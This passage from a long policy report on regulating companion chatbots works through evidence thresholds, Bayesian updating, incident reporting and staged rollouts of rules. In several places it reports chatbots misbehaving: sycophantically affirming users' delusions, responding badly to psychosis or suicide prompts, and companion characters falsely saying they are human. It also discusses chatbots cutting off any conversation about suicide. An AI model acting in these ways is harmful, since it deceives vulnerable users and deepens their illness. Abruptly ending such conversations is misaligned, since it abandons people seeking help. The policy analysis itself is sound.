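Their proposed remedy is *minimum viable evidence*. Researchers often have to show that a product causes harm before they are allowed to test ways to make it safer. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, the two scientists would run both kinds of research at the same time. A panel would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing interventions. It could consist of affected people, the general public or a "science court" of experts who make rapid assessments. The panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety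 tests secret.

This lower threshold is only for starting a test, so it doesn't support a ban. A test might show that the intervention is useless. If this system had existed before states required chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, a test might have shown first whether the reminders help.

It is reasonable to ask whether a company's refusal to share data says anything about its product. Suppose that half of all companion apps are harmful. Companies refuse to share data about 80% of the harmful apps, and about 40% of the harmless ones because of privacy or trade secrets. Among the apps whose makers refuse, the share that are harmful is:

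(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

With these invented numbers, a refusal raises the probability of harm from 50% to 67%, which is some evidence but no substitute for a study. The stronger argument is that a company benefits from withholding evidence as long as the lack of evidence protects it. The presumption of a defect in the EU's new liability directive addresses the same problem.

A company that won't share data may not allow tests inside its product either. Researchers can test some safeguards from outside, such as with a browser extension, but they can't change how a chatbot replies to a suicidal user. Lowering the evidence threshold won't make tests of those replies possible unless a regulator can order the company to cooperate.

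Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, is interested in another of Orben and Matias's ideas, a public "Bad if true" list of possible harms. Early reports of severe incidents would put a harm on the list, and later evidence would move it up, down or off. Scientists could still insist on strong evidence before calling a harm confirmed. The list would work much like a drug regulator's record of safety signals and carry the same risk that journalists and legislators may treat an entry as a finding.

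### What the critics of early rules accept

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, opposes many of the chatbot laws that states have passed or proposed. But its report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), doesn't recommend that legislators wait for proof. Ambrose writes that recent child suicides, shootings and cases of radicalisation "establish a clear need" for effective rules. These are individual cases, the same kind of evidence most state legislators have used.

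Ambrose wants safeguards aimed at "documented harms", including rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts, standards for AI that offers professional services, and better parental controls. Parents could also set a flag on a child's device to tell apps that the user is underage. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, time limits and warning labels, and tells legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy".

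Ambrose has a point about California's time limits, for which the evidence is thin. Sycophancy is a harder case. Case reports describe chatbots repeatedly affirming the delusions of people who ended up in hospital, so sycophancy is a documented harm if case reports are enough. Requiring proof of causation would rule out acting on sycophancy, but it would also rule out the safeguards for suicidal children. A better reason to treat the two differently is that "excessively sycophantic" is hard to define, while most people can recognise an instruction for suicide.

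The flag would spare adults from proving their age, but it would protect only children whose parents turn it on, and children with the least attentive parents may need protection most.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, are more concerned with how people describe the evidence. They examined the research behind US reports on social media and teenagers from the American Psychological Association, the National Academies and the Surgeon General. The reports cited 617 different academic articles, with less than 1% overlap, although the types of study were broadly similar. Some citations didn't support the claims attached to them. For example, the American Psychological Association cited studies of laptops distracting students in class to show that young people struggle without time limits on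 social media.

Errors like this can lead to rules that don't work, or that take something useful away from the people they are meant to protect. The study is about social media, but the risk is at least as great with chatbots, where the research is newer and at least one review has already overstated it. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski write that policy decisions "necessarily proceed despite incomplete information". They ask for honesty about how incomplete it is, and don't conclude that governments should wait. Legislators can easily do this by stating in the law or its official analysis what they know, what they suspect and what would change their minds.

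### Facts and errors

Two of the three reports made opposite recommendations without disagreeing much about the facts. The National Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The Surgeon General found too little evidence to conclude that social media is "sufficiently safe", and wanted to limit children's access. These findings are compatible because the National Academies asked for evidence of harm, while the Surgeon General asked for evidence of safety.

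Some disagreements are also factual, such as how far to trust a randomised trial that finds little effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of a language-learning app. Long-time users asked to stop for a week would forget very little, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Trials that take a chatbot away could miss lasting harm for the same reason. Two weeks without ChatGPT won't necessarily end a delusion or restore a lost friendship. This is a good reason not to treat such trials as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that lasting harm occurs.

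More research could settle some parts of the chatbot dispute but not others.

| Disputed claim | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy chatbot use raises the rate of psychosis | Fact | Linked company and hospital records |
| A two-hour daily limit makes teenagers healthier | Fact | A randomised trial of the limit |
| Missing a real danger is worse than imposing a useless limit | Which error is worse | A political decision, informed by the likely costs |
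| Companies that hide data should face a lower threshold | Mostly fairness and incentives | A political decision |

Haidt and Rausch (2026) are among the few who say openly which error they consider worse. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, they argue that wrongly judging social media unsafe would do little harm, because children would mainly have to wait until about 16 to open accounts. Wrongly judging it safe would be catastrophic, they say, because millions of children could suffer. They therefore ask readers to use the civil courts' standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

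Their openness is admirable, but their conclusion doesn't follow from their premise. They say the civil standard fits when neither error is much worse than the other, then argue that one error is far worse. If that is right, a probability well below 50% should be enough to act. They may also underestimate the harm a mistaken restriction would do. In a survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted, or as if they have people who would support them through tough times.

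The harm from wrongly restricting chatbots depends more on the specific rule than on the technology. A mistaken ban on replies that help a child hide suicidal plans would harm almost nobody, but a mistaken ban on all companion chatbots for minors may take away the only thing some isolated teenagers confide in. Somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance that these chatbots seriously harm teenagers could reasonably support the first ban and oppose the second.

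## How can the evidence threshold be calculated?

The evidence threshold is the probability of serious harm at which a rule becomes worthwhile. A simple formula calculates it from the rule's cost and how much harm the rule would prevent, so a 30% chance of serious harm may justify one rule but not another. Nobody has measured the costs and probabilities required for chatbots, so for now the formula is more useful for showing which disagreements matter than for producing a reliable number.

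### The formula

Suppose that an obligation costs C whether or not the harm is real. If the harm is real, the obligation averts an amount B of it. C includes what users lose as well as what companies pay, and it has to be in the same units as B. If p is the probability that the harm is real, the obligation averts pB on average, so it is worth imposing when:

pB > C, or p > C / B

A duty whose burden is a tenth of the harm it might prevent is justified if the probability of preventing that harm is at least 10%. The threshold rises to 50%, the civil courts' standard, when the burden is half the harm. Bradford Hill reasoned similarly, but without numbers.

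The idea of a threshold comes from medicine, where a doctor often has to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the *net* benefit of treating somebody who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating somebody who doesn't. Pauker and Kassirer have therefore already subtracted the cost of treatment from the benefit. In the terms used here, their B is B − C and their H is C, so the two formulas agree:

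1 / [1 + (B − C) / C] = C / B

The probability p is the chance that chatbots cause this kind of harm at all, not the chance that they will harm a particular user. If the harm is rare, B is already smaller, so a legislator who also lowered p would count the rarity twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about a similar mistake with blood clots, where the outcome that treatment prevents also defines the disease.

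### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A legislature is considering two obligations to protect minors who use companion chatbots. If the chatbots cause serious psychiatric harm, they cause 100 units of it a year. A duty to refer users in crisis would avert 10 of those units and impose a burden equal to 1.5 units, mostly through false alarms and useful conversations cut short. A ban for minors would avert only 60, because some minors would get round it, and would impose a burden equal to 36.5 units through age checks and lost companionship. The ban's figures include the effects of keeping the referral duty for those minors.

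| Choice | Cost | Harm averted if real | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referral instead of no rule | 1.5 | 10 | 15% |
| Ban instead of no rule | 36.5 | 60 | 61% |
| Ban instead of referral | 35 | 50 | 70% |

The last row is the relevant one for the ban, because the legislature could choose referral alone. At a probability of 65%, the ban would do 2.5 units more good than harm (0.65 × 60 − 36.5), but referral would do 5 (0.65 × 10 − 1.5). A legislator who compared the ban only with doing nothing would therefore impose it too early. Using Pauker and Kassirer's formula without subtracting the cost from the benefit would be a worse mistake, because it would put the ban's threshold at 38% instead of 61%.

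### How evidence changes the probability

The legislature starts with a 10% probability that the harm is real, or odds of 1 to 9. Each new study multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of its result if the harm is real divided by the probability of that result if the harm isn't real.

| Latest evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
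| None | | 1 to 9 | 10% | No rule |
| Case series | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% | Referral |
| Cohort study | 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% | Referral |
| Randomised trial | 5 | 60 to 9 | 87% | Ban |

The case series is enough evidence for referral, but the ban requires evidence from the trial. A legislature could therefore act on the first reports of harm without committing itself to the ban.

The trial's ratio of 5 could mean an 80% chance of a positive result if the harm is real and a 16% chance if it isn't. The 16% is higher than the usual 5% false-alarm rate because the trial might measure something milder than illness, such as attachment, which could rise without anybody becoming ill. A negative result would then have a 20% chance if the harm is real and an 84% chance if it isn't. It would multiply the odds by 20/84, or about 0.24, and reduce the probability that the harm is real from 57% to 24%. The ban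 would look much worse, but referral would still be worthwhile.

A negative result is quite likely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that randomised trials of social media tend to find small, conflicting or null effects, and most trials of chatbots so far have found little effect on average mental health. But a null result from a trial too small to detect the harm should barely change the estimated probability that the harm is real. If a trial had a 10% chance of a positive result when the harm was real and a 5% chance when it wasn't, a negative result would multiply the odds of harm by 90/95, which would lower a probability of 57% only to 56%.

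### How far the answer moves

The ban's cost is hard to estimate because it depends on how much isolated teenagers would lose. If the cost were 20 instead of 36.5, the threshold for moving from referral to the ban would fall from 70% to 37%, and the cohort study would justify the ban. If the cost were 50, the threshold would be 97%, and even the trial wouldn't justify it. Neither change would affect the case for referral.

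The cohort study's likelihood ratio is also doubtful, because loneliness could explain part of the association. If the ratio were 8 instead of 4, the probability would reach 73% before the trial, enough to justify the ban. If loneliness explained the whole association, the ratio would be 1, and even a positive trial would leave the probability at 63%. With a positive trial, the ban would be justified only if the cohort study's ratio were at least 1.4.

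Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the studies don't share a bias. Suppose both the case series and the cohort study use hospital notes, and doctors have begun to blame chatbots because of news coverage. If the harm isn't real, the case series has a one in three chance of wrongly suggesting it, and the cohort study would normally have a one in four chance. But if the case series is wrong because of news coverage, the cohort study will probably be wrong too. Suppose that chance is 75% and, for simplicity, that both studies would certainly find a real harm. The cohort study's ratio is then 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3. The probability of harm after both studies is 31% instead of 57%, and a positive trial raises it only to 69%, just short of the threshold for the ban.

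Ten more studies of the same notes would add little evidence, and less than a single study with a different weakness, even if that study were no better designed.

People who agree on the facts can also value the outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much a decision-maker minds harm from a treatment compared with harm from the disease. A legislator who gave double weight to harm caused by the law would need a 30% probability to support referral and would never support the ban, because its weighted harm would exceed all the harm it could prevent.

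### When is it worth waiting for another study?

A study can improve a decision only if its result could change that decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) applied this to medical tests by defining two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should test only when the probability is between the two thresholds, neither test nor treat when it is below the lower one, and treat without testing when it is above the upper one.

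The invented trial is useful for choosing between referral and the ban only if the probability starts between about 32% and 91%. Below that range, even a positive result wouldn't justify the ban, and above it, even a negative result wouldn't rule it out. The cost of running the trial would narrow the range.

After the cohort study, at 57%, the trial has about a 53% chance of a positive result. The ban would then be better than referral by 50 × 0.87 − 35, or about 8.5 units a year. The expected value of running the trial is therefore:

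0.53 × 8.5 ≈ 4.5 units a year

If the trial used resources equivalent to 10 units, its benefits would make up for them in a little over two years. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, point out that research is worth less if something else is about to change, such as a drug's price. A chatbot trial could be worth less for the same reason, because the model may be about to change.

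The trial is no reason to delay referral. At 57%, referral does about 4.2 units more good than harm each year, and the trial can go ahead while referral is in force.

#### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Waiting is more valuable when acting now would be hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A government that waits can use later information about the consequences to decide whether to build, an option it loses once it has built. Economists call this advantage *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that an irreversible action can still be the right choice if its benefits are large enough.

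For chatbots, irreversibility can be a reason to act early or to wait. A death can't be undone, which favours acting early. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. Suppose companies spend 100 units on age-check systems for the ban, which works out to 10 units a year over ten years of use. If the legislature repealed the ban after one year, the companies couldn't recover the other 90. A crisis banner is easier to reverse because a company can switch it off in an afternoon.

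A ban can also make it harder to find out whether it was necessary. Fisher and Hanemann use the term *dependent learning* for cases where only the activity itself can provide the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill a few wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. Similarly, if no minors use companion chatbots, researchers cannot follow a group of young users to see who becomes ill.

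This can justify holding back even above the threshold. Suppose a stronger cohort study had raised the probability to 75%. An immediate ban would be better than referral by 2.5 units a year (50 × 0.75 − 35), but it would make the trial impossible. If the legislature instead kept referral for a year and ran the trial, there would be a 36% chance of a negative result. That would reduce the probability to 42% and make referral better than the ban by about 14 units a year. The expected gain from waiting would be:

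0.36 × 14 ≈ 5 units a year

This gain would last as long as the result stayed relevant, while the 2.5 units would be lost only once. But some of that loss would be harm to children whom an immediate ban would have protected. A legislator who gives extra weight to deaths should include that weight in B, which makes waiting less attractive.

How much use has to continue depends on the question. A supervised study of a few thousand teenagers could measure attachment, but Claxton and colleagues note that rare or long-term harms may appear only once a product is widely used. A ban would also produce some evidence. If psychiatric admissions fell among 17-year-olds but not among 18-year-olds, who could still use the chatbots, that would be a good sign that the ban was working.

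### Value judgments inside the research

In the formula, scientists estimate p and legislators decide how serious each error would be. Some philosophers doubt that these jobs can be fully separated. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no hypothesis is completely verified, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in such a decision *inductive risk*.

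Scientists could report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner objected that "the probability is 57%" is also a hypothesis that the scientist has to accept. This is true, but it doesn't weaken this proposal much, since a scientist can report a range and explain what it depends on.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) gives a stronger answer, that value judgments affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the three tumour counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some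 of the slides, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

Counting every borderline slide as cancer will tend to make regulation too strict, and counting none will tend to make it too lax. Douglas argues that pathologists have to consider which error would be worse. Hiding the dose from them would help, but they could still recognise the higher doses from other liver damage on the slides.

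Researchers face the same problem when they read psychiatric notes to judge whether a chatbot made somebody worse, as the Vanderbilt team did. They can't easily hide the chatbot from whoever makes that judgment, because the notes describe it. If they count doubtful cases as harm for fear of missing a danger, and a legislature then lowers its threshold for the same reason, the same caution is counted twice. Researchers could largely solve this by reporting one number with the doubtful cases and one without them, so that legislators can decide how cautious to be.

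### Are invented numbers worse than none?

The calculation could make a guess look like a measurement. *Causal Humility*, a 2026 paper about judging whether algorithms are fair, argues that "unresolved" can be a more accurate finding than a firm conclusion that hides important uncertainty. That is good advice for a scientist asked whether chatbots cause psychosis, but a legislature has to either pass a bill or not, and if it waits, it accepts whatever harm occurs in the meantime. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision.

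The objection is right about the decimals. Nobody could know that a ban costs 36.5 units and not 30, so a legislature should try a range of numbers and see whether its decision changes. Suppose one legislator starts with a 5% probability that the harm is real and another starts with 20%. Using the original likelihood ratios, they would reach these probabilities:

| Latest evidence | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
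| --- | --- | --- |
| Case series | 14% | 43% |
| Cohort study | 39% | 75% |
| Randomised trial | 76% | 94% |

After the case series, they narrowly disagree about referral, which needs 15%. After the cohort study, they agree on referral but disagree about the ban, which needs 70%. After the trial, they agree on both, so they don't have to settle whose starting point was right, as long as somebody runs the trial and the result is positive.

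Drug regulators have begun to accept explicit starting probabilities, as in the FDA's draft policy *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that a company could define success as a high enough probability that a drug's effect exceeds some useful minimum. Conventional trials also depend on earlier beliefs, such as how large an effect to look for, but Ji argues that writing them down lets others challenge and test them. The draft also allows weighing the consequences of approving a useless drug against those of rejecting a good one, although a blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), criticizes this part as very general.

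Researchers have calculated evidence thresholds for medical treatments by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective treatment against the harm of rejecting an effective one. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated that the accepted chance of approving an ineffective treatment, usually 2.5%, should be 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have few alternatives and little time, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

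The people affected can help estimate some of the losses. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that asked heart failure patients to choose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits. The researchers used the answers to calculate a threshold of 3.2%, slightly more lenient than the usual one. They acknowledge that such losses can be hard to gauge, and device makers helped fund the work. A similar survey could ask teenagers and their parents how much risk they would accept to keep a companion chatbot. The teenagers who depend on one most might give the least reliable answers, but a rough estimate of their loss would be better than leaving it out of C.

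## What can regulators require while causal evidence is weak?

A regulator that doesn't know whether chatbots cause psychosis can still collect better evidence, ban replies that nobody defends, and introduce a rule in a way that shows whether it works. These are *provisional measures*, which a government imposes while evidence is incomplete and must review as more arrives. The table lists such measures in a practical order.

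| Obligation | Evidence that starts it | Main cost | What it teaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report incidents, keep logs, open data to researchers | A credible safety signal | Staff time; risk to privacy | How often harm occurs, to whom and with which model |
| Stop specified dangerous replies | Tests or transcripts that show the behaviour | Engineering; false alarms | Whether companies can fix the behaviour |
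| Limit design features | A trial or cohort study linking the feature to a harm | A less useful or enjoyable product | Whether the feature matters outside a trial |
| Restrict access | Good evidence of injuries that lighter duties don't prevent | Lost support; age checks | Whether users do better without the product, if there is a comparison group |

The order isn't a queue, and a government can ban suicide instructions without waiting for a year of incident reports.

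### Counting incidents

Existing laws on AI incidents mostly miss chatbot harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The EU's AI Act covers more, but nobody has to publish the reports it requires. That leaves databases built from news stories and volunteers' reports, but in *AI in Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) points out that most people have never heard of them and so won't report anything to them.

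A reporting duty needs a standard case definition, or companies will count different things. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records the Danish search of about 54,000 patients' records as one incident, although the search found 38 possible cases of harm. Other entries in the same monitor are about a single death.

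Definitions that depend on a diagnosis are hard to apply. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, pairs of clinicians read 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group. The clinicians agreed about whether delusions were present in 71% of the accounts. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Kappa was only 0.35 for whether the person had a new mental illness, but much higher for hospital admission (0.74) and suicide attempts (0.73).

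A workable definition would therefore be based on events. A company might have to report any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric admission it learns of if the person had discussed suicide or an apparent delusion with its chatbot in the previous 30 days. The company wouldn't have to decide whether the chatbot was to blame. Many of these events would have happened anyway, so the reports could point to possible harms worth investigating but couldn't be used to count injuries caused by chatbots.

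#### Why a count needs a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues write each monitoring question in a fixed form that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. In their main example, they ask in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support about either.

Raw counts were an unreliable measure of how much harm increased from 2024 to 2025. In one database, matching entries rose from two to 12, and the estimated number of harmful instances rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated instances came from two entries, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but only one case from 2024 and three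 from 2025 remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles.

The team then estimated the totals from usage figures and OpenAI's published test results:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an unsafe response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an unsafe response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

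Each conversation with a chatbot had become safer, but many more people were having them, so the middle row alone would wrongly suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating", though their uncertainty model gives that label only a 59% weight.

The figures are rough. The team applied OpenAI's results to every company, and those results came from deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The yearly totals also hide a reversal. The team assumed that 60% of responses were unsafe until July 2025 but only 8% from October. With their estimate of 243 million weekly US users in December 2025, of whom 0.15% have such conversations, the number of unsafe conversations that month would be:

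243,000,000 × 0.0015 × (52 / 12) × 0.08 ≈ 126,000

The monthly average for 2024 was 200,000. On these assumptions, even the absolute number had fallen by the end of a year in which the total rose. Regulators should therefore ask for monthly figures for each model version.

#### Reporting that punishes candid companies

OpenAI's disclosure made its record look worse, while Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If reporting stays voluntary, companies are better off not publishing such figures.

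Making everyone report the same measure solves part of this, but companies that look harder will still find more. Suppose that company A has 100 incidents per million users and detects 80% of them, while company B has 200 and detects 20%. A reports 80 and B reports 40. A regulator could estimate each company's detection rate by running test conversations through its system, then divide:

A: 80 / 0.8 = 100

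B: 40 / 0.2 = 200

Regulators should penalize companies for missing or false reports, but never for a high number alone. Companies will still worry that lawyers will use the reports against them. A legislature could reduce that worry by keeping individual reports confidential while publishing the adjusted rates.

### Would a Yellow Card work for chatbots?

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) already runs the Yellow Card scheme, a public channel for reporting suspected drug reactions. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose adapting the scheme to AI-related mental health harms. They argue that doctors see the patients, developers have the conversation records, and regulators have the power to act, so someone has to connect the three.

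The scheme already covers some chatbots. Makers of software that counts as a medical device must report serious incidents, and MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example. But some mental health apps are legally wellbeing products, as Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance for people using mental health apps* explains, and general assistants aren't sold for a medical purpose. Extending the scheme to both wouldn't be a big change, because it already takes reports about e-cigarettes, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Yellow Card Scheme*.

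Getting people to use it would be harder. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, interviewed 200 people for the MHRA, including patients, teenagers and health workers. Few users had heard of Yellow Card, and nobody, including the professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report an app. Most users said they wouldn't report harm at all, because they didn't know how, doubted it would change anything, or expected to be too unwell. Reporting also doesn't get them treatment or compensation. Participants suggested that apps explain the scheme at first use and periodically ask whether the app is causing problems, linking to Yellow Card if the user says yes.

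A reporting button inside the chatbot would help, but somebody who believes the chatbot is conscious is unlikely to press it. In the support group's data, the share of accounts that mentioned loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher among those written by relatives, partners and friends than among those written by users. The reporting form should be open to families and easy to find without logging in to the user's chatbot account.

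The MHRA also asks doctors to report suspected inaccuracies in AI tools, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. If the same rule covered general chatbots, reports of harmless wrong answers would make the serious cases hard to find. An adapted Yellow Card scheme with a narrower definition of what to report would give regulators a cheap way to notice new kinds of harm. It couldn't measure how common a harm is, because it would count only the cases people report.

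### Logs, health records and ordered studies

Incident reports are much more useful if the conversation still exists. Au Yeung and colleagues compare secure logs to an aircraft's flight recorder, and acknowledge the privacy problem. Keeping every conversation indefinitely would be excessive and would conflict with rules such as SB 1119's default deletion of stored conversations. One compromise is to delete logs after 90 days unless someone reports an incident, in which case the company must preserve them along with the model version. That would lose the beginning of many cases, since the median length of use was 12 months among the 64 people in the support group's data for whom it was known.

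Regulators should normally receive aggregate figures, and see a conversation only with the consent of the user (or the family, after a death) or under a court order. If people learned that officials could browse their chats, some would stop confiding in any chatbot. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and found that they expected privacy protections that the law doesn't give them.

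Researchers need details of individual cases as well as totals. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describes a system in which clinicians would file a brief report on each suspected case, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. The system would store names separately, and researchers would analyse the data in a secure environment. This is a realistic first step, but it starts from people who became ill. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies also share borderline cases, in which worrying use led to no reported harm. Without those cases, researchers can't tell which features of a conversation predict illness.

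Regulators can also order companies to hand over what they know. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 3–0 to send such orders to seven companies, according to its announcement. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to respond. It asked, among other things, how each company measures, tests and monitors negative effects before and after release (Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*). Legislators may wait much longer for the findings, because the agency often takes years to publish a report from such an inquiry, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

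An order like this can only obtain evidence a company already has. To get new studies, a regulator needs the power to require them, which the FDA used on varenicline's manufacturer. A reasonable trigger would be a signal in two independent sources, such as incident reports and hospital records. The company would pay for the study, and the regulator would choose the researchers, who would publish their plan in advance and their results whatever they were. Small companies could share the cost of one study. Interim results should be due within a year, because final results are of limited use if the model has already been retired.

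### Safeguards that need only a transcript

Some rules forbid a behaviour, so evidence that the behaviour occurs is enough to justify them. Regulators don't need a cohort study to ban a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, supplying a method, helping a child hide a suicide plan or telling patients to abandon their medication. Such failures are easy to find. For example, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports a study in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to prompts that suggested psychosis.

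Regulators could also require apps to answer truthfully when users ask whether a character is human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, put that question to companion characters in November 2026. One on Character.ai answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said he was "quite human". This duty would be better targeted than a reminder every few hours because it informs people when they want to know. It would spoil some fiction, but the app could put the true answer on a separate line beneath the character's reply.

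These duties have little downside if companies implement them well. But some companies may comply by ending any conversation about suicide, as Miers and Yeh predict. Morrin compares this to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. In psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines a dropped call can interrupt someone who is calming down. Morrin concedes that this evidence, which comes from human helpers, doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm. It is still a good reason to write rules that restrict dangerous content but let the chatbot continue the conversation.

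Compliance tests should use long conversations, because a model that gets worse as a conversation continues could still pass a one-message test. When OpenAI tested its models over 40 turns, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version's performance remained steady.

### Limits on design and access

Vecchione and colleagues think crisis rules take effect too late. Most of their participants started using chatbots for work or study and moved on to personal matters, often without noticing. The chatbots' constant availability, automatic validation and lack of a natural stopping point then kept them coming back. The researchers want companies to be accountable for those features as well as for what the chatbot writes in an emergency.

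A crisis banner probably does nothing about dependence, but accounts from 18 people who already relied on chatbots, with no comparison group, can't show which feature to change. They are a reason to test design limits before requiring them. Some limits are easy to try. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing conversations after finding that long ones were more likely to go wrong, and it could lift the cap at any time. A regulator could justify a similar cap at night if a trial showed that users slept more and didn't just switch to another app.

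Restricting access needs the strongest evidence, because the same interviews show what some people would lose. One participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate. Others had lost their insurance, had moved away from their friends or didn't want to burden them. The researchers cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health care in the US. Before closing a product to a group of users, a regulator should know that safer replies and design limits have failed to prevent serious injuries in that group. It should then restrict only what is necessary, such as romantic role-play for minors, and require enough notice that nobody loses a companion suddenly.

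### Introducing a rule in stages

If a rule starts everywhere on the same day, nobody can separate its effect from the effects of a new model, a school holiday or a change in the news. A regulator can avoid this by introducing the rule region by region in random order. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, the method used in the Replika study, with the regions still waiting for the rule as the comparison group.

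Suppose a night-time limit starts in half the regions. Emergency visits for self-harm fall from 50 to 46 per 100,000 teenagers there, and from 50 to 49 elsewhere. The estimated effect is:

(46 − 50) − (49 − 50) = −3

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the rule's effect at 4. An effect of 3 would be very hard to distinguish from chance. By the formula used earlier for cohort studies, researchers would need about 8.4 million teenagers in each group to detect it. They would need about 700,000 to detect a fall from 50 to 40, and somewhat more in practice, because teenagers in the same region resemble each other. For most rules, researchers will learn more from a staggered start about sleep, hours of use or calls to crisis lines than about rare injuries.

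American states are already introducing chatbot rules at different times, though not by design. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in a single year, with differing requirements. Ambrose objects that this patchwork will complicate compliance without protecting children. The differences between states could still produce evidence about the rules' effects, but it would be hard to interpret because the states that legislate first differ from the rest and each passes several duties at once. A company may also apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would leave no comparison group.

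Staggering the rollout by user avoids some of these problems. A company can give the new limit to a random half of its accounts, or a regulator can begin with under-16s and compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds. Any staggered rollout makes some people wait longer for protection. That is acceptable for a time limit that may do nothing, but a ban on encouraging suicide should apply to everyone immediately.

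### Review dates and exit conditions

Trade law has a useful model for rules made on weak evidence. Article 5.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, the World Trade Organization's food-safety treaty, lets a country adopt a measure provisionally. There are four conditions:

1. the scientific evidence is insufficient;
2. the country relies on the pertinent information available;
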